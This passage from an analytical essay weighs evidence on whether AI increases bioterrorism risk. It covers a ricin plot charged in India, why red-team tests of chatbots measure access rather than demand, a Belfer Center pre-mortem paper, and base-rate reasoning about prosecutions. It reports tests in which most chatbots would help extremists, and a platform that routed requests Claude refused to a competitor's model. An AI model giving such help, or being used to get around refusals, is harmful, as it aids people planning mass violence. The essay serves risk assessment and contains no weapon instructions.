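Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable. A sustained effort by an untrained person to cause an epidemic would have been notable, so the absence of such a case is slightly reassuring. However, such a person might have used another company's model, or asked questions that looked too innocent for anyone to notice.

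A case in India is better evidence that someone wanted to kill many people with a biological agent. In September 2026, India's National Investigation Agency charged a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men with plotting a mass poisoning in public places, according to IBTimes UK's *Doctor Charged in ISIS-Linked 'Bio-Terror' Plot To Carry Out Mass Poisoning* (2026). Investigators allege that the men planned to use ricin and worked with Islamic State handlers abroad.

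If the allegations are true, the plot shows that people who want many deaths do sometimes choose biology. But ricin is a toxin and does not spread between people, so it could not have started an epidemic. The men also allegedly had handlers, so they do not count as lone actors. The summary of the charges describes no role for AI, so the case is not evidence that AI changed anyone's choice of weapon. The plot fits the older pattern in which terrorists who turn to biology pick a toxin.

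### Why tests of chatbots measure access, not demand

Several organizations have tested whether chatbots will help people who seem to be planning violence. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, and ICCT cites another test in which most of the chatbots would support extremists. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported its own test.

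In such a test, a researcher plays the part of an attacker. The test can measure access, meaning what a real attacker could get from the model, but it cannot measure demand, meaning how many real attackers would ask, however many questions it includes.

Suppose a model gives harmful help in 10% of test conversations and a later version does so in 30%. If 100 people with serious intentions asked each version once, about 20 more would get help from the later one. If no such people asked, the change would not affect the number of attacks. The test results would be the same in both cases because they don't measure how many people with serious intentions ask.

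People who get an answer may also be unable to use it. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports a warning from the UK AI Security Institute that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real-world work. Tests of whether people can get such answers are still useful for deciding which safeguards to fix, but a model's failure to refuse is not evidence that attackers are waiting to exploit it.

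### Predicting the first major AI-enabled attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines who might carry out the first major attack with AI's help and how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the attack might occur. Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, is a co-author.

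These predictions are falsifiable, which is an improvement on most earlier warnings about bioterrorism, often too vague to test. But they cover cyber and chemical attacks as well as biological ones. If the first major event were a cyberattack, it could confirm that AI helps terrorists but would provide almost no evidence about whether people who want mass death would choose a contagious agent.

Even a biological attack would support the claim about novices only if investigators established that the attacker lacked the relevant training, that AI supplied skill the attacker could not easily have got elsewhere, and that the attacker had wanted mass death before turning to AI. A trained scientist who used AI to work faster would be a different kind of threat, as would a terrorist group with its own specialists.

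The cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest the first major attacker is more likely to be someone already committed to violence who uses AI to improve a familiar method. Boko Haram's members and the potential attackers MI5 caught both fit that description. The cases are a biased sample, though, because people planning ordinary attacks are more common and easier to catch than people working quietly on a pathogen.

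### Signs that the pool is growing

Several observations would be evidence that more people had become both able and willing to attempt such attacks, but none would prove it on its own, because each could have another explanation.

| Observation | What it would suggest | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| More people ask chatbots about biological weapons | Growing interest | Chatbots have more users, and students, journalists and safety testers ask too |
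| Extremists discuss pathogens as a practical option | Biology seems more feasible to them | Trolls and news coverage inflate the discussion, while serious plotters stay silent |
| Police find abandoned biological projects when they investigate other attacks | More people are trying biology before choosing another weapon | Police may be searching devices more thoroughly |
| Prosecutors bring more biological cases | More attempts | Most cases may involve toxins, and undercover operations may find people who would never have acted alone |
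| Untrained plotters get further than earlier ones did | AI is supplying missing skill | A plotter may have had expert help that nobody discovered |
| Novices do better in laboratory trials with AI | More people could become able | The participants have no wish to attack anyone and face none of the outside obstacles |

AI companies might see a change first, but their records are hard to interpret. One account that Anthropic investigated turned out to be a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. A person can also open many accounts, so counting accounts is not a reliable way to count people. Another platform that Anthropic investigated began using a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. A fall in blocked requests at one company could therefore mean that fewer people were asking or only that they had gone elsewhere, and companies would have to compare their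 records to find out which.

Prosecutions are easier to verify, but too rare to reveal a moderate change quickly. Righetti's main rates imply about 2.6 newly willing people a year. If one in 30 became publicly known, roughly the ratio some specialists suggested for ricin, we would expect one known case about every 12 years. If AI doubled the number of willing people, we would expect one about every six years. The chance of a decade without a known case would fall only from 42% to 18%, so such a decade would be weak evidence that AI had made no difference.

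A cluster of cases would be much more informative. The chance of two or more known cases within five years would be about 7% at Righetti's main rates, but less than one in 1,000 at the lower rate in the appendix, which implies about 0.2 willing people a year. Two well-documented attempts by untrained people to cause an epidemic in that time would therefore be strong evidence against the lower rate, unless one copied the other or the police had become much better at finding such people. To show that AI was responsible, investigators would also need records of why the plotters chose biology and what they believed they could do without AI.
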